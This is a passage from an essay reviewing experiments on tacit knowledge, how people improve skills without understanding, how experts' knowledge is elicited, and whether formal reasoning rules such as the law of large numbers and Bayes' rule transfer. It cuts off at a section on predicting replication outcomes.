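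An experiment on skin diseases supports this objection more directly. Doctors made diagnoses from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, probably because it drew their attention to things they would have missed. Experienced doctors did worse with the list, whether or not they saw the photograph afterwards. Every item on the list was accurate, but many were irrelevant to the diagnosis, and experienced doctors seem to have been better at ignoring these when they saw only the photograph. A study that gave them only written lists would have underestimated their skill.

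Meehl's findings still stand despite the objection, since the clinicians in his review had more information than the formulas used and still did worse. But the objection does limit where one can expect a formula to do better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein say that building a formula requires a list of the right cues, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that won't soon change. A bank deciding on personal loans has all of these. A biologist deciding whether to believe a surprising new result may have hardly any similar cases, and she won't know the outcome until somebody repeats the experiment.

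## Experiments on improving without understanding and on putting skill into words

Most professionals have studied some theory, so records of their accuracy can't show how much people learn from practice alone. Experimenters can instead give people a task that is new to them, let them practise, and then test how well they do it and how well they understand it.

### The wheel experiment

In 2019, Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues reported an experiment with 140 students in Lille. The researchers built a wheel with four spokes that rolled slowly down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could be set in 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. Each student had five attempts to find a fast arrangement and earned more money the faster the wheel rolled.

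The wheel's speed depends partly on its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning. A weight's contribution grows with the square of its distance from the axle, so a weight in the outermost position, at about 37 centimetres, contributes about 33 times as much as one in the innermost position, at 6.5 centimetres. Moving weights closer to the axle therefore helps the wheel go faster. The speed also depends on the centre of mass. If the top weight is a little further out than the others, the wheel is lopsided and gets a better start. The best wheels balance these two effects.

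The students worked in chains of five, with each student representing a generation. Every student after the first saw the last two wheels the previous student had tried and their speeds. After making five attempts, each student said which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

In the first 14 chains, the average speed rose from 124 metres an hour among the first students to 146 among the fifth. This shortened the descent from about 29 seconds to 25, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. But students at the end of a chain understood the wheel no better than students at the start. The first students judged 4.6 of the ten pairs correctly on average, and the fifth judged 4.5. Random guessing would average 3.3.

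In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next one. The theories made no clear difference to the wheels' speed, and understanding barely rose. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one covering both inertia and the centre of mass, and 18 received one covering neither. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly tried balanced wheels with the weights near the axle. They did better than other students on questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect.

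So a chain of people can come close to the best design by keeping what works, even if they understand little of why it works. The participants weren't trying wheels blindly, though, since they tended to avoid the arrangements that were bad in both respects. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the study, said that "learners do not tinker at random" and pointed out that imperfect understanding is still some understanding.

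### Whether the students understood more than they showed

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon thought the test of understanding was at fault. They believe that people improve tools largely through "technical reasoning", the ability to work out how physical objects will behave. A member of the group explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that "no difference" was never the right answer in the Lille test. A student who assumed the three answers were equally common might choose it for a third of the pairs and get all of those wrong. The Lyon group built its own wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In this experiment, both understanding and speed rose along the chains.

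Every student had the "no difference" option, so it can't by itself explain why the Lille scores stayed flat, but it may have made the test too crude to detect a small improvement. The margin of error in Lille also allowed for a gain of about a quarter of a question from each student to the next, which would add up to one extra pair in ten over a whole chain.

*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a later experiment in which participants received only partial or degraded information from the person before them. The system and people's understanding of it still improved together, and the chains of participants gradually converged on similar solutions. This suggests that people worked out what was missing, which they couldn't have done by copying alone.

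*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants who could all pass on written theories. The researchers scored each theory from 0 to 4. The scores rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories also built faster wheels. Scores on the Lille questions about pairs of wheels were unrelated to theory scores or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that building wheels doesn't train people to compare pictures of them, so the Lille test had measured the wrong thing.

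That is a reasonable criticism of the test. However, theories and speeds both improved along the chains, so they could be correlated even if neither affected the other. And because the Gothenburg participants inherited theories as well as wheels, their results don't show how well they would have done with the wheels alone.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, complains that Osiurak and his colleagues sometimes treat causal understanding and technical reasoning as the same thing and sometimes don't. They also describe technical reasoning as "nondeclarative", meaning that people can use it without being able to state it. On that definition, technical reasoning is itself tacit, so a student could be good at it and still write a poor theory. Both groups could then accept that people improve the wheel without a correct explicit theory,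 and would disagree only about how much an unspoken grasp of physics helps. Derex, in his entry on cumulative culture for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls it an open question whether such progress depends on causal reasoning or is only helped by it.

The wheel experiment also tests only one kind of progress. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving a design that uses familiar natural effects from finding new effects to use. The students only had to move weights along spokes, not think of something comparable to sending electrical pulses across a laser beam instead of along it. Trial and error with little understanding might be much less effective at producing ideas like that.

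### Wrong theories that survive practice

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, used the wheel again to test whether good feedback corrects a bad theory. They gave 160 people one of four theories written by earlier participants, and another 40 none. The misleading theory said that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical weights. Everyone then had five attempts and saw the exact speed after each. Finally, they chose a last wheel for three times the usual payment and wrote a theory of their own.

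| Theory given | Gave the same theory at the end | People given no theory who wrote it | Final wheel, compared with people given no theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 0% | Faster |
| Inertia only | 63% | 43% | Faster |
| Centre of mass only | 45% | 18% | No clear difference |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% | No clear difference |

People who were given no theory built faster wheels over time, but none of them arrived at the correct theory. Nearly a third of those given the misleading theory still held it at the end. People in every group kept experimenting, trying almost five different wheels in five attempts. But those given the misleading theory mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and these could get faster without exposing the mistake. Similarly, a cook who believes that searing seals in the juices can get better at cooking meat without discovering that the belief is false.

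These results support the claim that skill can grow without correct theory where feedback is good. They also show that theory can help, because people who received the correct theory, or just the part about inertia, built faster wheels than people who received none. Each session lasted only about 20 minutes, and people might have dropped the misleading theory if they had made a few hundred attempts.

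### The sugar factory

In 1984, the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent tested whether explaining a task to people helps them do it. Their participants managed a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ each turn, and tried to keep its output at 9,000 tons. The computer followed a rule that they didn't know:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

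Output is in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds. The rule is confusing because the same workforce can have opposite effects. If the factory has just produced 6,000 tons, employing 800 workers will raise output to about 10,000. Keeping those 800 workers will then lower it to about 6,000.

Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Instructions on how to run it improved their answers but not their performance. The instructions improved performance only when people had to give reasons aloud for each decision. This is good evidence for Ryle's view that someone can have a rule without being able to use it, and for Yudkowsky's hope that a rule becomes useful when people connect it with what they are doing.

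The skill may come from remembering what worked. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found in 1995 that people did best in situations they had already handled correctly. Such memories would be enough to control a factory that keeps returning to the same few states, but not a new kind of factory.

### Predicting from several uncertain cues

The same four weights always make the wheel roll at about the same speed, whereas an interviewer's results depend partly on luck. Psychologists study problems like the interviewer's with artificial tasks. A participant might see three numbers that stand for a patient's test results, predict how ill the patient is, learn the right answer and go on to the next patient. The experimenter knows exactly how well each number predicts the illness, because she chose the relationship.

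People often learn slowly in these tasks when they see only the outcomes. In 1973, Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues found that people who already knew how the cues were related to the outcome predicted less accurately if they were also told the right answer each time. They probably changed their approach after mistakes that were only bad luck. Karelaia and Hogarth's review supports a similar conclusion.

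Learning would be slow even for someone who kept perfect records. If a cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, a statistician needs about 47 cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and about 194 if the correlation is 0.2. An interviewer who hires ten people a year would need almost twenty years to collect 194 cases.

In 1994, Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck showed people combinations of four cards, each of which made rain or sunshine more likely, and asked them to forecast the weather. Patients with amnesia improved as quickly as other people over the first 50 forecasts, although they remembered little about the session afterwards. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people learn what such cues predict without being aware of it.

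But in 2006, David Lagnado and colleagues asked healthy people, while they were still making forecasts, how much they were relying on each card. Their answers matched their forecasts fairly well. Some knowledge may therefore look tacit only because researchers ask about it too late or in the wrong way, and the same could be true of experts' knowledge.

### What experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for asking experts better questions. An interviewer takes a surgeon through an operation one step at a time instead of just asking her to describe it. He asks what she has to decide at each point, what she looks for, what else she could do and what a beginner would get wrong. He may then compare her account with other surgeons' and ask them to correct a draft. The interviews in which neonatal nurses identified signs of infection used these methods.

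In 2012, the educational psychologist Richard Clark and colleagues published a comparison of ways to get trauma surgeons to describe an emergency operation on an artery in the leg. Four surgeons described it from memory, and five did so with surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them. Those who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. They knew how to make these decisions and did so when they operated, but they didn't think to mention them. A full interview with one more surgeon produced a much more complete account than any of the others.

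The 70% figure is very approximate because it comes from only ten surgeons. Surgeons may also disagree about which decisions are necessary, so some of the omissions may have been differences of opinion. A better test is whether the fuller instructions help trainees. In a 2004 trial, George Velmahos and colleagues randomly assigned 26 new surgical interns to learn how to place a tube in a large vein, either in the usual way or in a course based on cognitive task analysis. When the interns later did the procedure on patients, those who had taken the course completed an average of 12.6 of the 14 steps on a checklist, compared with 7.5 for the others.

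The checklist may have favoured the new course, which taught the same steps. But the interns who took the course also needed only about half as many attempts to find the vein, which matters regardless of the checklist. A 2013 review by Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found that training based on cognitive task analysis improved results by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average trainee would do better than about 81% of people who had learned another way. Many of these courses probably also differed from the usual ones in other ways, such as how carefully they were planned, so the interviews may not account for all of the improvement.

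### Rules inferred from what experts do

Interviews still depend on experts' ability to answer. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by starting from what experts do, like the formulas that imitate clinicians. They gave 320 conversations to the language model GPT-4o. Each included a novice's reply and an expert maths tutor's reply to the same mistake by a young pupil. They asked the model to extract the experts' way of thinking, and it produced a list of eight steps.

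They then recruited people online who had never tutored maths, and randomly assigned about 100 to each of five groups. One group used the model's list. Another used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed from cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors. Each person replied to five pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table gives the average amount by which the novices' replies scored below the experts':

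| Guide | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| From the model, without any examples | 0.48 |
| From the model, with examples but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| From the model, with examples and no limit | −0.09 |

Novices who used the unrestricted guide inferred from examples did about as well as the experts, and half a point better than novices who used the interview guide. That advantage was clear only for caring, where it was 0.8 points, and the difference in usefulness could easily have been due to chance. The model's guide tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. The interview guide also mentions encouragement, but only as one of ten optional strategies, so a novice could easily overlook it.

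This is weak evidence that the model found something the experts couldn't put into words. Tutors surely know to encourage a child who has made a mistake, and many could say so. In another part of the study, where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college website and a university teaching centre produced overall scores similar to those from the model's guide. But the model's guide led to more useful replies than the general tips, so it seems to contain something specific to teaching maths.

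The scoring is another limitation. Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to rate some of the replies. The tutors' ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). No one measured whether the pupils learned any maths, so a kind reply that left a child as confused as before could still get a good score.

Even a guide that worked perfectly might not describe how the experts think. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle predicts how a rider should steer, but she doesn't have it in mind when she steers. This matters if the aim is to discover what experts know, but not much if it is to teach novices.

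### Novices in a biology laboratory

Tutoring is an easy case for written guidance because tutors' replies consist of words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of laboratory work, which people also have to do with their hands. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to either language models or only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, where they attempted five tasks that were parts of a larger piece of work.

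About 5% of the people with language models and 7% of the others finished the main series of tasks. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The margin of error ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so the models could have helped a good deal or not at all.

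Language models made a much clearer difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on biology questions and programming tasks at a computer. The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though they gave no clear benefit on one set of longer written answers. The novices in the laboratory may have struggled partly because they lacked skill of hand and eye, but comparing the two studies can't establish that this was the only reason, because they used different tasks and measured success differently. A beginner in a laboratory can also fail because she plans badly or runs out of time.

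The laboratory trial took place in 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then. A better model might give clearer advice or recognise a mistake from a photograph, so the result can't show how much laboratory skill written advice can never convey.

### Not yet written down, or impossible to write down

Written instructions can fail because experts keep something back, as some of the laser builders did. In other cases, the experts don't have the knowledge either. An essay on the blog Nintil describes how American engineers tried to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, decades after production had stopped. They had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project, but they still needed years of work and millions of dollars. The material depended on an impurity that nobody on the original team had known about. Even a skilful interviewer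 couldn't have learned this from the team, so somebody had to discover it by experiment.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words but easy to record in another way. A cook may not be able to say exactly how brown a quiche should be, but a learner could pick this up from videos of a cook making many quiches. As Nintil notes, this works only if there is something to see, so a video of a person meditating would teach hardly anything.

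An expert's failure to explain her skill is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could explain it. The surgeons who left out most of their decisions might have seemed to rely on something beyond words until an interviewer asked about each decision in turn. A stronger test, missing from Collins's fieldwork, would randomly assign novices either to work beside an expert or to use only the best possible instructions, including videos. If the apprentices did better, the difference would estimate what the instructions had missed. Part of it might come from encouragement or the expert's quick feedback on mistakes rather than from tacit knowledge.

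Even this experiment couldn't prove that a skill is impossible to write down, because better instructions might shrink the difference. The trial in the biology laboratory compared two sources of written advice and had no group of apprentices, so it didn't attempt this.

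## Experiments on teaching formal rules of reasoning

The guides that surgeons and tutors helped write each cover a single task. A formal abstraction, such as the law of large numbers, is worth teaching only if people can also apply it to subjects their teacher never mentioned. Psychologists call this transfer, and for most of the 20th century they thought it rarely happened.

### Thorndike's rectangles

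European schools had long taught Latin and mathematics partly in the belief that they trained the mind in general, but the American psychologist Edward Thorndike doubted this. Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles by telling them the true area after every guess. They became much better at judging rectangles, but improved less at judging other shapes. Judging even neighbouring sizes seemed to take partly separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. That difference is based on ten guesses at each size and could be luck, but the researchers found more such jumps than luck could easily explain.

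Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only if the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who learns that he tends to guess areas too low can correct for this with any shape. In 1924, Thorndike compared the progress of more than 8,000 high-school pupils on tests of reasoning, and found that the subjects they had studied made little difference.

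In 2025, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported equally poor transfer in arithmetic among 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them could work out complicated prices in their heads, but they struggled with sums that were no harder when these were set out as they would be at school. Children from nearby schools who had never worked in a market had the opposite problem. Only 1% of them could answer a market question that more than a third of the working children got right.

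However, Thorndike's subjects were practising a perceptual skill, and nobody had taught them a rule. There is no obvious reason why such a skill should help with anything else. His theory even allows rules to transfer, since a rule that applies to two problems could be one of the elements they share.

### Twenty-five minutes on the law of large numbers

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether people could learn a rule in the abstract and then apply it widely. They chose the law of large numbers, which they explained as meaning that a larger random sample is likely to be closer to its population. They recruited 347 adults and high-school students from suburban New Jersey and randomly assigned them in groups to five kinds of preparation.

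People in the "rule" condition read four pages about sampling, then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn that held 70% blue and 30% red. She drew four samples of one gumball, four of four and four of 25, and wrote on a blackboard how far the share of blue in each sample was from 70%. The typical gap for these sizes is about 46, 23 and 9 percentage points. People in the "examples" condition read three everyday problems, each followed by an explanation of how the law of large numbers applied to it. A third group received both kinds of training, which took about 25 minutes. A fourth group read only a one-sentence definition of the law with a brief example, and a fifth received no training.

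Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems, six of each type:

- Probabilistic problems made the role of chance obvious. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each, and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which is better.
- Objective problems concerned things that people can measure, such as sports results or car repairs, but didn't mention chance.
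- Subjective problems concerned personal impressions. In one, a student has to choose between two colleges after hearing his friends' opinions and visiting the colleges himself.

An answer scored 1 if it ignored statistical ideas, 2 if it used them badly or vaguely, and 3 if it used them well. A good answer to the slot-machine problem pointed out that Keith had played only a few times. The scorer didn't know which training anyone had received. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

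| Training | Answers using statistical ideas | Share of those that were good | Good statistical answers, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The full training doubled the share of good statistical answers. A reminder that the law existed made almost no difference, so people had apparently learned something from the longer lessons. The abstract lesson about gumballs worked as well as the everyday examples. The examples were all of the objective type, but they helped just as much with slot machines and colleges as with sports results. Fong and colleagues ran a second experiment with 166 university students, who each saw examples of only one type. The training improved their answers to that type no more than their answers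 to the others.

A little training might also lead people to complain about small samples even when the sample was large. To check this, Fong and colleagues gave three of the 18 problems large but biased samples. In one, a foreman tests 300 cases of new bottles to see whether they jam the filling machine, but his mechanics have just serviced the machine. The researchers looked for mistaken complaints about sample size in seven problems. In four, trained people made them no more often than untrained people. In the other three, about 16% of trained people made them, compared with 10% of untrained people.

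The test favoured the training in two ways. It came straight after the lesson, and the booklet told trained participants that the law might help. Fong and colleagues had also chosen problems that some people could answer without training, so the lessons may have sharpened an idea people already had. Training didn't remove the difference between types of problem. Across all groups, people used statistical ideas in 75% of answers to probabilistic problems but only 33% of answers to subjective ones.

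### Weeks later, and without a reminder

Fong and colleagues tested whether students would use statistics when nothing prompted them to. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, calling a randomly chosen half in the first week of the course and the other half in the last. The interviewer said she was surveying students' opinions about sport, and none of the men suspected otherwise.

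Students had to explain why the winner of baseball's Rookie of the Year award for newcomers usually does worse in his second season. A winner has probably been lucky as well as good, and his luck is unlikely to be as good the next year, but many people say instead that success has made him lazy. The share of students who gave any kind of statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end. The share of those answers that were good rose from 12% to 38%, so good statistical answers rose from about 2% of all answers to about 14%. Students also had to explain why batting averages as high as those in the first two weeks of a season never last, and good statistical answers to this question rose from about 12% to 35%. They did not improve on two other questions, one about tie-breaks in squash and one about a study of married athletes.

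This is better evidence of transfer than the laboratory experiments, because the students had no reason to connect the call with their course. But after a term of statistics, about six in seven still didn't give a good statistical answer to the question about the rookie. Fong and colleagues also had no comparison group of students who weren't taking statistics, so other courses or a term's experience might explain some of the improvement.

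In 1991, Fong and Nisbett tested how long the effects of the short training lasted. They taught students the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability tests, then gave them problems from both subjects. Students who took the test immediately did equally well in both. Those who took it two weeks later did worse in the subject they hadn't seen examples from, though still better than people with no training. The complete transfer in the 1986 experiments therefore depended partly on testing students soon after the lesson. Other psychologists objected that the students might have been comparing new problems with remembered examples, as Kuhn's physicists do, rather than applying an abstract rule. In 1995, Kosonen and Winne reported that similar lessons also helped schoolchildren.

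Researchers have also tried to teach people to avoid the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a more detailed story is more probable. The best-known test describes a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Many people rank "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 1989, Franca Agnoli and David Krantz taught people the rule with diagrams of overlapping circles. Trained people made the mistake on about 44% of such problems, and untrained people on 73%.

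Those participants knew they were supposed to use the lesson. Truong (2022), in *Transfer Success on the Linda Problem*, repeated the experiment online with 453 people and didn't tell some of the trained participants what the lesson was for. This group did several unrelated tasks before getting the Linda problem among a set of others. They still made the mistake less often than people who had read about the 1920s instead. But most participants finished the session within an hour, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

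### Graduate students in four fields

Scientists usually learn rules of evidence over several years. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) compared graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. The researchers gave first-year and third-year students the same kind of test, then retested many of the first-years two years later.

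| | First-years tested | Third-years tested | First-years retested two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 213 | 50 | 77 |
| Medicine | 127 | 48 | 87 |
| Psychology | 25 | 33 | 24 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 26 (some in their fourth year) | 18 |

One part of the test covered statistics and research methods. In one question, a mayor defends his police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to choose the fact that would most damage this claim. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. Another part of the test covered "if–then" rules, and a third tested verbal reasoning to check for general improvement.

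In both comparisons, psychology students improved a great deal at statistics and methods, medical students improved substantially, and law and chemistry students showed no clear improvement. Among the students tested twice, those in law, medicine and psychology also got better at if–then problems, but those in chemistry didn't. All four groups improved slightly in verbal reasoning. Practice at the test doesn't explain these results, because 129 other medical students who took it twice, six weeks apart, did no better on any of the reasoning sections the second time.

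Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students of psychology and chemistry at the University of California, Los Angeles. The psychologists there improved less than those in Michigan, and the researchers found that this was because more of them worked in "natural science" areas, such as the physiology of the brain. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, adjusted for differences in the students' admission scores:

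| | Statistics and methods, first year | Third year | If–then problems, first year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-science psychology | 41% | 64% | 33% | 52% |
| Natural-science psychology | 47% | 36% | 53% | 36% |
| Chemistry | 29% | 34% | 39% | 31% |

### Why the chemists did not improve

Lehman and colleagues thought the difference came from the kinds of causes each field studies. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with causes that only sometimes produce their effects, and with people who differ in several ways at once. Medical students learn, for instance, that smokers also tend to drink more coffee. Chemists mostly study causes that always produce the same effect, and chemistry students at Michigan took no statistics in their first two years.

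The results for students of natural-science psychology seem to support this explanation. According to Lehman and colleagues, these students learned the same rules as other psychology students but had much less practice in applying them to everyday events. If that is why they didn't improve, lessons in formal rules may do little without such practice. But there were only eight of them in the first year and nine in the third, and the researchers separated them from the other psychology students only after noticing that the overall improvement was small. Their scores fell by 11 points, probably by chance, which suggests how unreliable results from such small groups are.

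An impure reagent or a warm laboratory can confound a chemist's results as badly as coffee drinking can confound a medical study. But chemists can often purify the reagent or control the temperature, so they may learn to remove confounders physically instead of allowing for them when they interpret results. The test asked about topics such as police chiefs and eagle sightings, so it wouldn't have measured that skill. A chemist might score badly on it and still be an excellent judge of claims in chemistry.

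The students chose their fields rather than being assigned to them at random. Those who chose psychology may have been more interested in human behaviour, and might have improved at answering questions about it whatever they had studied. The students tested twice had similar initial scores on statistics and methods in all four fields, but that doesn't guarantee that they would have improved at the same rate with the same training. Psychology students may also have seen problems very like the test questions in their lectures.

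The chemistry group also shrank, because 13 of its 31 members left the programme. Weaker students were more likely to leave, which should have made the third-years look better than the first-years, so the departures can't explain why they didn't. But with only 18 chemists to retest, the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

Two later studies fit part of the explanation. In 1990, Lehman and Nisbett reported on tests they had given Michigan undergraduates at the beginning and end of their degrees. Social-science students improved more at statistics and methods than students of natural science and the humanities did. But natural-science students improved a lot on if–then problems and social-science students didn't, which is nearly the reverse of the result for graduates. In 1997, VanderStoep and Shaughnessy found that students reasoned better about everyday events after a course in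 research methods than after one in developmental psychology. Both groups were studying psychology, so the difference is less likely to be due to the kind of person who chooses the subject.

### Courses in logic

Some formal rules are much harder to teach. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, B, 4 and 7. People have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people miss the 7. In 1986, Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver found that even a whole university course in logic didn't improve how well students did on such problems.

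Yet people find the same problem easy in other forms. An airport official who must make sure that everyone entering the country has had a cholera vaccination readily sees that she should check the people entering and the people without the vaccination. Cheng and Holyoak also gave people a version that mentioned no particular situation, in which anyone who wants to take "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". About 60% solved it, compared with 20% for the original cards, which suggests that people can reason about more than concrete situations. A brief lesson about obligations also helped people with these problems, although the course in logic had not.

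Nisbett and his colleagues concluded that teaching works best for rules that people have already partly learned from everyday life, such as those about permission, causes and sample size. This would explain why a 25-minute lesson using gumballs helped more than a term of logic. Formal training can therefore be expected to help less with rules that have no everyday equivalent, and these may include some that matter for judging scientific claims. One example might be the back-door criterion for choosing which variables to adjust for.

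### Psychologists who misjudged their own samples

People who have studied statistics for years can still have poor intuitions about it. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (first published in 1971), Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked 84 people at meetings of the American Psychological Association and the Mathematical Psychology Group to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a significant result (z = 2.23, meaning the effect was 2.23 times its typical random error). They then asked how likely it was that the results from ten more people would be significant on their own, by a one-tailed test.

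The typical answer was 85%. A more reasonable estimate assumes that the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested. Halving the sample then divides the expected z by √2, which gives 2.23/1.41 ≈ 1.58. A one-tailed test requires 1.645, so the second experiment has slightly less than an even chance of a significant result. Tversky and Kahneman put the chance at 48%. Only nine of the 84 people answered between 40% and 60%.

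These psychologists surely knew that small samples are unreliable, but they greatly underestimated how unreliable. Fong and colleagues gave a different kind of test to 33 technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all with doctorates and many courses in statistics. They asked the staff why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after an excellent first meal is usually disappointed. About 80% of the staff mentioned that one meal might not be typical, compared with 5% of students who hadn't studied statistics. So training may help people notice that chance matters without teaching them how much. Fong and colleagues gave full marks to answers that recognised the role of chance, and didn't test whether people could judge the size of its effect.

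Tversky and Kahneman also explained why researchers don't learn this from experience. When a second experiment disappoints a researcher, he looks for a cause, such as a difference between the two groups of volunteers, and usually finds one, so he never sees how much results vary by chance. They recommended that researchers calculate the chance of success instead of trusting their impressions. A formal rule is therefore useful even to someone whose intuition never improves, as long as he remembers to do the calculation.

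### Bayes' rule in whole numbers

Yudkowsky solved his breast cancer example by counting women. Someone who uses Bayes' rule with the percentages instead has to work out

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%

With his counts, the answer is the 80 women with cancer out of the 1,070 who test positive. Such counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies, already reflect how common the disease is, so nobody has to account for it separately.

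In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people 15 problems of this kind without teaching them anything. They reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problem gave percentages, and in 46% when it gave natural frequencies. A 2017 review by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a similar improvement but much lower success rates, about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Rewriting the question produced much of the improvement one might have hoped for from a course in probability, but most answers were still wrong.

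Natural frequencies can also make teaching more effective. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials that took less than two hours. One taught people to insert probabilities into Bayes' rule, and the other taught them to turn percentages into natural frequencies. Both groups could apply what they learned to new problems, but the second group learned more and remembered it better in the following weeks. So people can learn to change the format themselves, which matters because medical leaflets and journals often give only percentages.

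In 2025, Nicole Steib and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 515 students of law or medicine. Some took one of four short courses and others took none. All four courses improved the students' answers. The most effective course used a "double tree", a diagram that divides the same group of people first by whether they are ill and then by their test result, and also in the reverse order. This course worked about equally well for students who were good and bad at mathematics. A course that taught the probability trees common in schools was less effective.

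These studies show that people can learn to do the calculation, but the problems supplied all the numbers and made it fairly clear that a calculation was needed. A doctor with a worried patient first has to realise that it matters how common the disease is, and may then have to find out.

### Training forecasters

Most of these experiments scored people's reasoning against an answer the researchers considered correct. The forecasting tournaments that produced the superforecasters instead scored predictions against what later happened. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran a team in these tournaments, the Good Judgment Project, and randomly assigned some of its volunteers to training in probability.

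The training took less than an hour. It taught people to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. For example, someone estimating how likely a president is to lose office within the year might first find out how often presidents in similar countries do so, then consider the details of this president's situation. The training also encouraged people to average several estimates and warned them about common mistakes, such as overconfidence.

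Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training improved forecasters' Brier scores by between 6% and 11% in each of the four years. If an untrained forecaster always gives a 55% chance to whatever ends up happening, her score is about 0.20 on the version that squares the gap between forecast and outcome. A 10% improvement would lower it to about 0.18, the score she would get by saying 58%. The gain is small, but it took little training and lasted for months on questions about wars, elections and currencies that the lesson hadn't covered.

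Because forecasters were randomly assigned to training, their interests or intelligence are unlikely to explain the difference. It is less clear which part of the training helped. Later versions also gave advice about politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want, so formal rules may not account for all of the benefit. The control group received no lesson, so the trained forecasters might also have done better because they tried harder.

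The tournament's format also helped its forecasters, who got clear questions, had to give a numerical probability and eventually learned whether they were right. The men who answered the telephone survey about baseball had none of this help, and most of them didn't use what they had learned. A scientist reading a new paper is in some ways more like them, since nobody asks her for a probability and she may never find out whether the result was true.

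## Tests of how well people judge published findings

Readers rarely find out whether they were right to believe a surprising paper. Large replication projects have made it possible to check, because researchers can ask people to predict each replication's outcome before anyone knows it.

### Betting on replications

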